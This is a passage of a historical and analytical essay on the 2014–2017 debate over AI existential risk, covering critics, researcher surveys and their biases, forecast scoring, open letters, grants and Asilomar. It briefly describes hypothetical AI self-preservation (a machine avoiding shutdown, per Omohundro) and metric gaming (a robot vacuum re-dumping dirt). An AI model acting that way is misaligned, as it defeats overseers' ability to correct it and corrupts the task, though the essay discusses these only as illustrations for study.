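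Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz took a position between Davis and Bostrom. Dietterich was then president of AAAI, and both men had been on its 2009 panel. In "Rise of Concerns about AI", published in *Communications of the ACM* in October 2015, they were still sceptical about an intelligence explosion, but now gave a reason. They thought the idea conflicted with what computer scientists know about the limits that complexity places on learning and reasoning, as Walsh also argued a few months later. They accepted that machines might still make significant jumps in ability by redesigning themselves.

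Most of the article was about risks that they considered real: programming errors, cyberattacks, machines that take instructions too literally, the handover of control between people and machines, and effects on jobs and wealth. Their example of taking instructions too literally was a self-driving car whose passenger tells it to get to the airport as quickly as possible. A car that followed the order literally would drive at 125 miles an hour and endanger everyone on the road.

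Russell had described the same fault in general terms the year before. A system optimising a goal that depends on only some of the variables it controls will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. The car's goal, for example, includes time but not pedestrians. Dietterich and Horvitz rejected the premise about speed, and Russell was worried about superhuman machines, but they agreed on what could go wrong with the goal and that this was a problem for AI research to solve. Dietterich and Horvitz wanted systems that would stop and ask for directions when necessary, and Russell compared safety to containment in fusion research, which physicists treat as part of building a reactor.

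Their middle position has held up fairly well. Literal-mindedness, cyberattacks and programming errors did become practical problems, and adding a clear sentence about priorities to the shutdown experiments is the kind of ordinary engineering they had in mind. The position is weakest where it relies on complexity theory to rule out an intelligence explosion. The limits from complexity theory apply to the hardest cases of a problem, and Cunningham and colleagues, who had a decade more data, still could not settle the question.

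### Whether the debate was a distraction

In *The Myth Of AI*, published on Edge, Lanier (2014) argued that talk of machines taking over "distracts us from what the real problem would be". He imagined cheap printed drones that kill people. He said it makes no difference to the victims whether teenagers, terrorists or an AI system sends the drones, so society should deal with the drones and stop worrying about the algorithm. He also thought that describing software as an independent mind hid the people whose work it used. Automatic translation, for instance, depended on new examples from millions of human translators, who were not paid for them.

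The drone example works because it holds the weapon fixed and changes only who controls it. People who worried about superintelligence expected the controller to matter, because a capable enough one could find other weapons when the authorities removed the first. Lanier replied in effect that no such algorithm existed, the same objection Ng made. His point about translators does not depend on any forecast, and it is more important now that companies train models on a large share of everything people have written.

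In June 2016, Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher who studied the social effects of data, argued in the *New York Times* that the worry about superintelligence was a distraction from harm that AI was already doing. Her main example in the article, "Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem", was software that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would commit another crime. ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the software was about twice as likely to have labelled black people high-risk as white people. Crawford suggested that the debate focused on superintelligence because its loudest voices were affluent white men, for whom the greatest threat might be a machine that could outcompete them, while other people were already facing discrimination.

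Crawford's claim was about attention and money, which are limited, and about who decides how to use them. She did not attack any of the four premises, and someone could accept her whole article and also believe that AI will probably cause human extinction in 2060. Advocates of work on long-term risk often replied that people can worry about two things at once. This is true of individuals, but it is less clear that a newspaper's front page or a legislature's timetable has room for both.

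A stronger reply is that the two problems overlap. When software maximises overall accuracy and has no goal for how its errors are distributed across groups, that distribution is another example of Russell's neglected variable. A way to build systems that respect what people care about, including things they forgot to specify, would help the defendant as well as humanity. This does not fully answer Crawford, because she also objected that courts had bought the software and used it on people who had no say, which better engineering would not change.

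Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of Crawford's factual claim in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, different groups read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its present harms, or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about harms such as bias and misinformation, which still worried them more. The experiments measured people's views just after they read a few headlines, but not where research funders sent their money or which bills legislators took up, which were the decisions Crawford most wanted to change.

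## What surveys of researchers found, 2009–2016

The researchers who argued in newspapers and on Edge volunteered their views, so their statements are poor evidence of how common each view was. Several groups tried to measure this with questionnaires, first at small meetings of people who already took human-level AI seriously.

Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel collected 21 paper questionnaires at AGI-09, the 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence. The answers were not anonymous, and the response rate is unknown. According to Müller and Bostrom, respondents gave a 50 percent chance of a machine that could pass a nine-year-old's school exams by 2030, one that could pass for human in a typed conversation by 2040, and one that could do research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045.

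Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom polled attendees at a 2011 conference on machine intelligence and got 35 anonymous replies, a 41 percent response rate. They asked by what year there would be a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance that "human-level machine intelligence" existed, assuming no global catastrophe halted progress. The median answer for a 50 percent chance was 2050. Müller and Bostrom report only the dates from these two polls, not what respondents thought of the risks. Many of the same people attended both meetings, so the two polls together still cover a small group.

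### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Bostrom wrote to about 550 people in four groups and asked when a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They also asked respondents to assume that such a machine would exist at some point and to divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

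| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance | Average for "on balance bad" | Average for "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and Theory of AI conference | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2048 | 17% | 18% |
| Two AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2040 | 12% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 10% | 2050 | 13% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2050 | 13% | 8% |
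| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2040 | 13% | 18% |

Müller and Bostrom concluded that experts saw a 31 percent chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. That figure depends heavily on who replied. People from the AGI conferences made up 20 percent of those invited but 42 percent of those who replied, while members of the Greek association made up 46 percent of those invited but only 15 percent of those who replied. Weighting each group by the number invited lowers the average for "extremely bad" from 18 percent to about 12 percent. The average is about 7 percent among only the Greek association and the most-cited authors, who mostly do technical work.

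Averages can also mislead in small groups. If three of 29 people said 70 percent and the other 26 said 1 percent, the average would be 8 percent, the same as the most-cited authors' average, even though nearly everyone in the group would be unworried.

The published dates are also slightly too early. When asked for the year by which there would be a 90 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence, 28 of the 170 respondents ticked "never". Müller and Bostrom left those answers out when they calculated the median, which was 2075. Counting "never" as later than any date would make the median later.

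The groups differed most on what would happen after machines reached the human level. The AGI group's median estimate was a 90 percent chance that machines would greatly surpass people in most professions within 30 years of that point. The most-cited authors put the chance at 50 percent, and they gave only a 5 percent chance to a fast takeoff, in which this would happen within two years.

### What Etzioni asked

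Oren Etzioni, who co-wrote the 1994 softbot paper and sat on the 2009 AAAI panel, thought Bostrom's surveys gave a false picture of the field. In 2016 he wrote to 193 AAAI Fellows, distinguished researchers chosen by the society, and 80 of them (41 percent) replied. He quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked only when we would achieve it. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent more than 25 years, and 25 percent never.

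Etzioni published the result in *MIT Technology Review* that September under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He reached this conclusion by treating anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and adding the 67.5 percent who said more than 25 years to the 25 percent who said never.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anybody about a threat. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" in the poll and was surprised to be counted among the unworried. Bostrom also thought the dates in his own survey were probably too early. Dafoe and Russell compared Etzioni's reasoning to ignoring the catastrophic risks of climate change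 because they are more than 25 years away.

They were right, because Etzioni had asked about only one of the four premises, ability. The 20 Fellows who answered "never" rejected that premise, so it is reasonable to count them as seeing no threat from superintelligence. The other 60 said nothing about what goals such a machine would have or whether people could correct it.

Dafoe and Russell also argued that the two surveys agreed on dates, since more than half of Bostrom's respondents thought it would take more than 25 years for human-level AI to become even 50 percent likely. They used the figures less carefully in two places. They remarked that Etzioni's headline could have been that 75 percent of experts think superintelligence is inevitable, but someone who thought it might take a thousand years would also naturally have answered "more than 25 years." They also wrote that more than half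 of the most-cited authors gave at least a 15 percent chance to a bad outcome. This suggests that concern was not confined to a few people, but the figure combines "on balance bad" with existential catastrophe and is based on 29 replies.

Etzioni responded on 2 November 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He also agreed that scientists should use data to assess claims about AI risk, and said this had been the point of his article. He neither defended nor withdrew his inference from "more than 25 years" to "not a threat". His sample was still better than Müller and Bostrom's in one way, because it contained nearly three times as many senior AI researchers. The poll would have been very useful if he had asked them about the outcome as well as the date.

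### The machine learning survey of 2016

By then, Grace and colleagues had asked a larger group both questions. Between 3 May and 28 June 2016, they surveyed authors from the two main machine learning conferences, and 21 percent replied. They fitted a curve to each respondent's estimates and averaged the curves. The averaged curve gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061, 45 years after the survey.

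Respondents also estimated the probability of different long-run outcomes from such machines. The median was 20 percent for an extremely good outcome, 10 percent for a bad one, and 5 percent for one described as "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)." At least half of the respondents therefore put the chance of an outcome that bad at 5 percent or more.

Later in the questionnaire, some respondents read an excerpt from Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine", his argument on Edge that highly advanced AI might be dangerous. Eleven percent said the argument did not point to a real problem, and 19 percent said the problem was not important. The other 70 percent considered it at least moderately important, though only 5 percent placed it among the most important problems in the field. Sixty-three percent said working on it at the time was less valuable than working on other problems, and about 8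 percent said it was more valuable.

These answers fit the second kind of response described at the start, which accepts the argument or leaves it open but says it is too early to act. This was apparently the most common view among machine learning researchers in 2016. The 70 percent figure should be discounted somewhat, because respondents read a well-known colleague's case for concern but no reply from a critic such as Rodney Brooks. Half thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was probably wrong, and 29 percent thought it was probably right. The median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that machines would become vastly better than people at everything within two years of reaching the survey's threshold.

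### How wording moves the answers

The 2016 survey also showed how unstable the forecasts were. The forecast was 45 years for machines that could do every task, but 122 years for the automation of all occupations. Because occupations consist of tasks, the second forecast should have been no longer than the first.

Forecasts for individual jobs showed the same contradiction. Depending on where they had studied as undergraduates, respondents expected an AI researcher's job to be automated in 80 to 124 years, but if the forecast about tasks was right, machines would be able to do that job within 45. Grace and colleagues assigned the questions randomly, so differences between the people who answered them are unlikely to explain the gap. People may find it easier to imagine a machine doing a task in the abstract than replacing someone they know at work.

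The form of the question also affected the answers. Some respondents gave the year in which the chance would reach 50 percent, and others gave the chance for a fixed year, such as 25 years ahead. Both forms should give points on the same probability curve, but the first produced dates about 30 percent sooner, for example about 36 years away instead of 50. Differences between respondents were larger. Those who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it to take 74.

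A single median year from any of these surveys is therefore a weak basis for a policy or a headline. Answers to the questions about bad outcomes are probably no more stable, since few respondents would have had a number in mind before the survey.

### Who answers

Even a perfectly worded question gives a wrong result if worried people are more likely to answer it. Suppose that 1,000 researchers receive a questionnaire. Two hundred of them are worried and would put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent, and the other 800 would put it at 2 percent. The true average is

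0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 2 = 5.6 percent.

Now suppose that half of the worried researchers reply, but only one in eight of the rest. Each group then sends 100 replies, and the response rate is 20 percent. The average answer is 11 percent, about twice the true average, and no one could detect the error from the 200 replies alone.

Some researchers declined to take part because they thought the subject was foolish. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". Their invitation may have encouraged such refusals, since it said that the results would go into Bostrom's book and gave the title, which includes the word "Dangers". To test for bias, they pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. Two came from the group of most-cited authors, and these two expected human-level machines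 sooner than the group as a whole did. The check offers no sign that sceptics had stayed away, but three answers are too few to rule it out, and the check covered only the predicted dates.

Grace and colleagues were more careful. They left the subject out of the invitation, kept the questionnaire to 12 minutes and paid people for completing it. They also compared respondents with a random sample of non-respondents and reported only small differences, although respondents had about 40 percent fewer citations on average and had spent 8.6 years in the field rather than 11.1. Neither seniority nor citations predicted the dates a respondent gave, so these differences probably did not skew the forecasts much. But comparing careers cannot detect the bias in the example above, because worried and unworried researchers could have the same seniority and citations.

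### How common concern was, and whether it was right

Only severe non-response bias could overturn the broad result of the 2016 survey. Even if everyone who ignored Grace and colleagues would have dismissed Russell's argument, about 15 percent of all the authors they contacted would still have thought it pointed to at least a moderately important problem. The true share was probably much higher, since people ignore surveys for many reasons. So it was wrong to say either that no serious researcher saw a risk or that most researchers thought the matter urgent.

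Surveys of opinion cannot settle whether the concern was right. Forecasters earn trust by being right repeatedly, and nobody has a record of predicting the effects of machines more capable than people. Grace and colleagues themselves cited a long study in which political experts predicted worse than crude statistical extrapolation.

Many respondents may not have known the arguments either. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people, mostly academic AI researchers. 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and the least concerned were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may seek them out. The response rate was 10 percent, and the sample included a small group of safety researchers, who would strengthen the pattern whichever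 explanation is right. But we can infer little about whether an argument fails from the low probability given by someone who has never heard it.

### The later rounds

The 2016 survey was the first in a series by the research group AI Impacts, which asked nearly identical questions each time. Researchers estimated when there would be a 50 percent chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than humans. Their estimate barely changed between 2016, when it was 2061, and 2022, when it was 2059. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that it then moved up to 2047 in October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and to 2042 in the fourth round, taken in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The estimated time remaining fell from 45 years in the 2016 survey to 18 years in the 2024 survey.

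Part of the jump may come from a change in the sample. AI Impacts surveyed authors from two conferences in 2022 and from six conferences and journals in 2023, which raised the number of respondents from about 700 to 2,778. The contradiction between the forecasts for tasks and occupations also remained. In the fourth round, the date for every occupation was 2098, 56 years later than the date for every task.

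According to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), the later rounds added a more exact question about the worst outcome: how likely was further progress in AI to wipe out humanity or leave people powerless in a similarly lasting and serious way? The median answer was 5 percent in 2023 and 10 percent in the fourth round, where the average was 18 percent.

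The doubling was less dramatic than it sounds. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 when a fairly small group in the middle changes its mind. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents in 2023, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. In the fourth round, the share was 51 percent across all versions of the question combined.

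The fourth round also had a lower response rate than the first. Portfolio reports 2,052 replies to 19,874 invitations, or 10 percent, and analyzes 1,580 of them. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies publish less than they used to. The answers were more than 18 months old when they were published.

Support for safety research grew more clearly. In 2016, 48 percent of respondents wanted society to give it a higher priority, and in the fourth round 72 percent wanted more of it. Respondents were divided on whether to slow down, with 34 percent preferring faster progress over the next five years and another 34 percent preferring slower. Forty-six percent thought a powerful AI with badly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 83 percent for the spread of false information. Portfolio also describes a different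 survey, in which more than 4,000 AI researchers named their main concern in their own words. Only 3 percent named existential risk, so a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent when asked may rarely think about it otherwise.

### Scoring the forecasts of 2016

Grace and colleagues also asked when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks, and respondents expected 20 of them within ten years. That period ended in mid-2026. Each forecast came from only a few dozen people. The tasks below were chosen because their results are fairly clear, not at random.

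| Task | Year with a 50% chance, as forecast in 2016 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at new levels of Angry Birds | 2019 | Late. People were still better in 2019 |
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | About on time. The program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019, though not in a tournament |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Late. No robot could do it by then |
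| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time | 2022 | Disputed. DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8 percent of active players in 2019 |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | 2024 | Late. No general-purpose robot could do it by then |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | About five years early. DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on the 57 standard games in 2020 |
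| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | About three years early, with the language models of 2022 and 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | About 24 years early |
| Routinely find and prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | About 2060 | Not yet settled |

The Putnam is an annual contest for undergraduates, so hard that the best score in 2024 was 90 out of 120. DeepSeek reported in November 2025 that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 on the 2024 problems. DeepSeek did not test the model under contest conditions, and the model used a great deal of computing power, but the forecast was wrong by decades even with a generous allowance for those differences.

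Mathematical research is harder to score. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026), a survey that began with graduate students at MIT, mentions a September 2026 announcement of an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. The announcement alone doesn't establish that the proof is correct. The 2016 wording also required a machine to do such work routinely and to choose the theorems itself, and people had posed this problem long before. Even so, 2060 now looks much too late.

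Researchers were too optimistic about robots and too pessimistic about writing and mathematics, so their forecasts would have been a poor guide to which abilities would arrive first. The order matters for the argument about risk because a machine needs to be good at mathematics and programming to help design its successor, but not at physical tasks such as folding laundry. Respondents in 2016 expected the automation of AI research to be among the last things on their list to arrive.

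## Open letters, funding and new institutions, 2014 to January 2017

Before 2014, very few employers paid people to work on existential risk from AI. Besides MIRI, the main one was the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005. In 2012 Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, started the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Both university centres were small, and neither was part of a computer science department. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of MIRI and the Oxford institute at about $1 million each.

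In January 2014, Google bought DeepMind, which Shane Legg had co-founded despite his fears about human extinction, for a reported $400 million or more. The news site The Information reported that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board as part of the deal, an early sign of concern inside a large company. Such a board could have had real power over a leading AI developer, but outsiders had no way to judge it, and three years later Google had still not named its members.

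The Future of Life Institute (FLI) did more than either university centre to bring in mainstream researchers. The physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre started it near Boston in March 2014 with Tallinn, Meia Chita-Tegmark and Viktoriya Krakovna. It also covered biotechnology and nuclear weapons, and volunteers did all the work.

### Puerto Rico

FLI held its first conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. About 80 people came, according to the institute's review of its year (Conn, 2015). Nine of the eleven members of the organising committee worked in AI. They included DeepMind's three founders; Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook; and Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had chaired AAAI's 2009 panel.

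That panel had not included Bostrom, Yudkowsky or anyone from machine ethics. The group photograph in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) shows Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Wendell Wallach with five of the panel's members: Margaret Boden, Tom Dietterich, Tom Mitchell, David Parkes and Selman. Vernor Vinge, Robin Hanson and Bill Hibbard also attended.

After a morning of overviews, the conference had four half-day sessions, on the economy, human-level AI, the intelligence explosion, and law and ethics. The organisers asked people in the second session to discuss only whether, when and how human-level AI would arrive, and to leave questions about machines' goals for the third. This separated the premises about ability and goals, which public debate often confused. In the third session, called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn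 and Elon Musk gave talks, and Legg, Vinge and Yudkowsky were among the panellists.

No journalists attended, and nobody could share another person's remarks without permission. The rule probably made people more candid, but outsiders can't tell what the sceptics said or whether anyone changed their mind. Conn wrote that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety beforehand, and that by the end "essentially everyone" had signed an open letter calling for research on it. She was describing her own institute's event, and people willing to spend a long weekend on the subject were probably more open to it than their colleagues.

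### What the letter left out

The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is only a few paragraphs long. The signatories agreed that AI was progressing steadily and might help to eradicate disease and poverty, and that researchers should study how to gain the benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls". They asked for more work on making AI systems robust and beneficial, writing that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter does not contain the words "superintelligence", "catastrophe" or "extinction". Its closest reference to these ideas is a mention of the 2009 panel as an earlier effort of the same kind.

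More than 70 people had signed the letter by 11 January, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and the total later passed 8,000. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Omohundro signed. So did Yann LeCun, Oren Etzioni and Toby Walsh, who all publicly disputed parts of the case for existential risk in 2016. Bloomberg reported in February 2015 that Tegmark had wanted to find common ground between people who thought superintelligence was a serious danger and people like Etzioni, who thought media coverage was maligning the field.

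People with such different views could sign the same letter because its wording was general. Yudkowsky could take a "pitfall" to mean human extinction, while Etzioni could take it to mean a faulty product. Almost everyone wants AI systems to do what people want, so a signature is very weak evidence of what the signer believed.

GiveWell, a charity evaluator considering whether to support the field, was unsure whether the signatories thought loss of control was worth researching. It argued that there was reason to act either way. If they did think so, the letter was expert support. If they had signed without thinking about it, the people best placed to examine the danger were failing to do so, and others should prepare for it. The second case is a fair argument that experts were neglecting the question, but it is not evidence that the danger is real. And if the conclusion is the same whatever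 the signatories believed, their signatures do little to support it.

### The research priorities

A longer document with the same title accompanied the letter, and it was much less cautious. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) wrote it with comments from people at the conference, and AAAI's own magazine published it. The short-term half covers jobs, law, privacy and weapons, along with four problems for computer scientists:

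- Verification: did I build the system right?
- Validity: did I build the right system?
- Security: can I stop other people from manipulating it?
- Control: if I built it wrong, can I fix it?

The difference between the first two is easiest to see in a proof. A verified system comes with a theorem that its behaviour will satisfy certain requirements if its environment satisfies certain assumptions. Even if the theorem is correct, the system can be harmful because the assumptions are false or the requirements are wrong. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible may repeatedly empty its container onto the floor and clean up the same dirt, which raises its total without making the floor any cleaner. No theorem can rule out mistakes of this kind in general, because nobody has a formal definition of what people would find desirable.

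The long-term half covers machines that surpass people at most cognitive tasks, under the same four headings. It includes Omohundro's argument that such a machine would avoid being switched off, and a recommendation for research on the intelligence explosion. The letter itself does not show how much of the case for existential risk is in the attachment.

Russell and colleagues defended this part by comparing it to home insurance, which is worth buying even though the house will probably not burn down. The comparison supports their claim that a non-negligible chance of disaster is enough to justify a modest investment. But an insurer pays out if the house burns, whereas safety research may turn out to be useless. A sceptic like Rodney Brooks, who thought such research was centuries too early, could accept the point about insurance and still doubt that the research would help.

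They also quoted the 2009 panel selectively. They kept its scepticism about an intelligence explosion, replaced the rest of that sentence with an ellipsis, and went on to its request for more research. The omitted words expressed scepticism about loss of control, which was the subject of that part of the document.

### Musk's money

At the end of the Puerto Rico conference, Musk announced he would give FLI $10 million for research. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, quoted his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". Musk was therefore treating the letter as evidence of expert agreement, though FLI had drafted it only days earlier, in wording general enough for almost anyone to accept.

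In March, the Future of Life Institute (2015) reported receiving about 300 applications for a total of about $100 million. It announced 37 winners on 1 July, so about one application in eight succeeded. The awards came to about $7 million. Musk provided up to $6 million, and the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder then closely tied to GiveWell, provided the rest. The amounts below are based on the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. The amount for projects is what remains of the $7 million.

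| Type of grant | Number | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research projects | 32 | about $5.05 million | 72% |
| Strategic research centre at Oxford and Cambridge, led by Bostrom | 1 | $1.5 million | 21% |
| Conferences and education | 4 | $448,807 | 6% |

The average project therefore received about $158,000. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives a lower total of $6.5 million, which would reduce the average to about $142,000. Either amount would pay for a student or junior researcher for a few years, but not for a laboratory.

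Some of the projects were directly about superintelligence. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI planned to build toy models of agents that do not resist correction, and Seth Baum planned to map the ways people might build a superintelligence and estimate the probability of each step. Others addressed present or near-term problems, such as legal liability for what autonomous machines do, human control of weapons, and effects on the economy.

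The third group of projects would be useful whether or not anyone built a superintelligence. Dietterich wanted AI systems to notice when they faced something their designers had not anticipated, and to ask people for help. Manuela Veloso worked on systems that could explain their decisions, and Owain Evans on inferring what people want from their choices, even when they procrastinate or plan badly. Another project dealt with planners that could not tell good side effects from bad ones, a problem Weld and Etzioni had raised with their softbot in 1994. Because the letter was worded generally, researchers could agree on what to study without agreeing on why it mattered.

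Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) called some cutting-edge topics, including deep learning, "somewhat under-represented". FLI had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew. Open Philanthropy suspected that the small budgets and long forms were part of the reason, but it had not asked the applicants. It thought the main risk was that the research would contribute nothing useful to safety, but it paid $1,186,000 because it wanted academics to find that applying was worth their time.

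### A separate letter on weapons

On 28 July 2015, Russell and Walsh presented another open letter at IJCAI, an international AI conference, in Buenos Aires. It called for a ban on offensive weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. The signatories argued that such weapons were feasible within years rather than decades, and that an arms race would make them cheap and common, "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They feared that terrorists, dictators and warlords would use them for assassination and ethnic killing.

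According to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), the success of the January letter prompted this one, and FLI helped with the text. Conn counted over 3,000 AI and robotics researchers and over 17,000 others among the signatories. Many people signed both letters, including LeCun, Etzioni, Horvitz, Peter Norvig and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind.

But the two causes are different, and signing the weapons letter did not show concern about superintelligence. The letter does not depend on any of the four premises, because a drone that kills the people its owner wants dead is pursuing its owner's goal and need not be very intelligent. Jaron Lanier, who thought talk of a machine takeover distracted people from cheap drones, could have agreed with nearly all of the letter.

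The call for a ban on autonomous weapons tested opinion better in one way, because it proposed a specific policy that people could reject. Ronald Arkin, who had designed the ethical governor for military robots, opposed a ban. He thought robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than frightened or vengeful soldiers do, and preferred a moratorium until they could.

### OpenAI, Berkeley and the Partnership on AI

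Musk also helped start OpenAI, a non-profit research company that Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others announced on 11 December 2015. Its backers pledged $1 billion, more than a hundred times what FLI had awarded in July, but it received less than $150 million in donations as a non-profit. The founders wrote in their announcement that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly". They wanted a leading laboratory that put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests, and they planned to publish most of their work.

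Unlike the grants, OpenAI responded to the risk by building the technology as well as studying its safety. Its founders argued much as Bostrom had in 2003, that somebody would probably build superintelligence anyway, so careful people should do it first. A weakness of both arguments was that another competitor might make everyone hurry. Publishing the research could stop one company from controlling AI, but it would also help careless developers catch up. Sutskever saw this problem early, and wrote to Musk in January 2016, in an email OpenAI released in 2024, that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI.

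Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI opened at the University of California, Berkeley, in August 2016 with a grant of about $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy. It was the first large centre for the subject led by a prominent AI researcher at a leading computer science department. Its other investigators included Selman and Michael Wellman, both members of the 2009 panel. The grant was nearly as large as FLI's entire first round of grants and went to one group working mainly on how machines can learn what people want.

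A month later, Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI, with Horvitz and DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman as interim co-chairs. The companies promised to study and discuss fairness, transparency, privacy, reliability and cooperation between people and machines, but their list did not include superintelligence. The partnership had no authority over what its members built. It mattered more as a sign that the largest companies now thought they should be seen to have a position on AI's effects.

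### Two official assessments

Horvitz had also endowed the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence at Stanford, which is to produce a report every few years. In his 2014 plan for the study, he asked whether superintelligences might one day threaten humanity and what research could reduce the danger. A panel of 17 people led by Peter Stone wrote the first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, which came out in September 2016. The panel included Brooks and five members of the 2009 panel, among them Stone and Etzioni.

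The panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", because nobody had built machines with their own long-term goals and intentions, or was likely to in the near future. The panel was more worried about unemployment, privacy and the unequal distribution of AI's benefits. This was a reasonable judgement about a typical North American city up to 2030, which the panel had chosen to study. But it did not answer Horvitz's questions, because a danger that might arrive in 2050 could deserve research in 2016 without being imminent.

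The White House published its own report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, that October. The government committee behind it agreed with what it took to be the consensus among private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. It concluded that concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It mainly argued that the government should do almost the same things in the near term whether or not the fears were justified: deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems, and fund research on longer-term ones.

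This argument is better than a simple appeal to distance, and it is consistent with the third group of FLI grants. It is less convincing for work that matters only if the fears are justified, such as stopping a superhuman machine from resisting shutdown. How much a government should spend on such work depends heavily on how likely the danger is, which the committee did not try to estimate. A research plan published alongside the report included long-term safety and value alignment as a subject for federal funding. President Obama was more relaxed in an interview with *Wired*, joking that somebody should stay close to the power cord.

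### Asilomar

FLI's second large conference took place at Asilomar from 5 to 8 January 2017. More than 100 people attended, including LeCun, Musk and Bostrom. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk described it as a sequel to the Puerto Rico conference (*CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference*, 2017). This time the organisers wanted a list of principles.

FLI had drafted a list of principles from recommendations in earlier reports on AI, and attendees commented on it before they arrived. At the conference, small groups discussed and rewrote the principles. The organisers then polled everyone and kept only those that at least 90 percent supported. The final list had 23 principles, five of them under the heading "Longer-term Issues".

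That threshold applied to each principle separately, so the poll does not show that 90 percent of attendees agreed with all 23. If exactly 90 percent had supported each principle, and their objections had been unrelated, only about 9 percent (0.9²³) would have accepted the whole list. The true share was probably much higher, since people who liked one principle would tend to like the others.

The principles were far more explicit than the letter of two years earlier.

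| Subject | Letter of January 2015 | Asilomar Principles of January 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits to AI's ability | Nothing | Avoid strong assumptions about them, "there being no consensus" |
| Superintelligence | Nothing | Develop it only for widely shared ethical ideals and the benefit of all humanity |
| Self-improvement | Nothing | Apply strict safety and control measures if it could be rapid |
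| Catastrophe | "Potential pitfalls" | Plan for catastrophic or existential risks in proportion to "their expected impact" |
| Near-term harm | Nothing specific, though the attached document covers jobs, weapons, privacy and liability | Protect privacy, share prosperity, explain failures and avoid an arms race in autonomous weapons |

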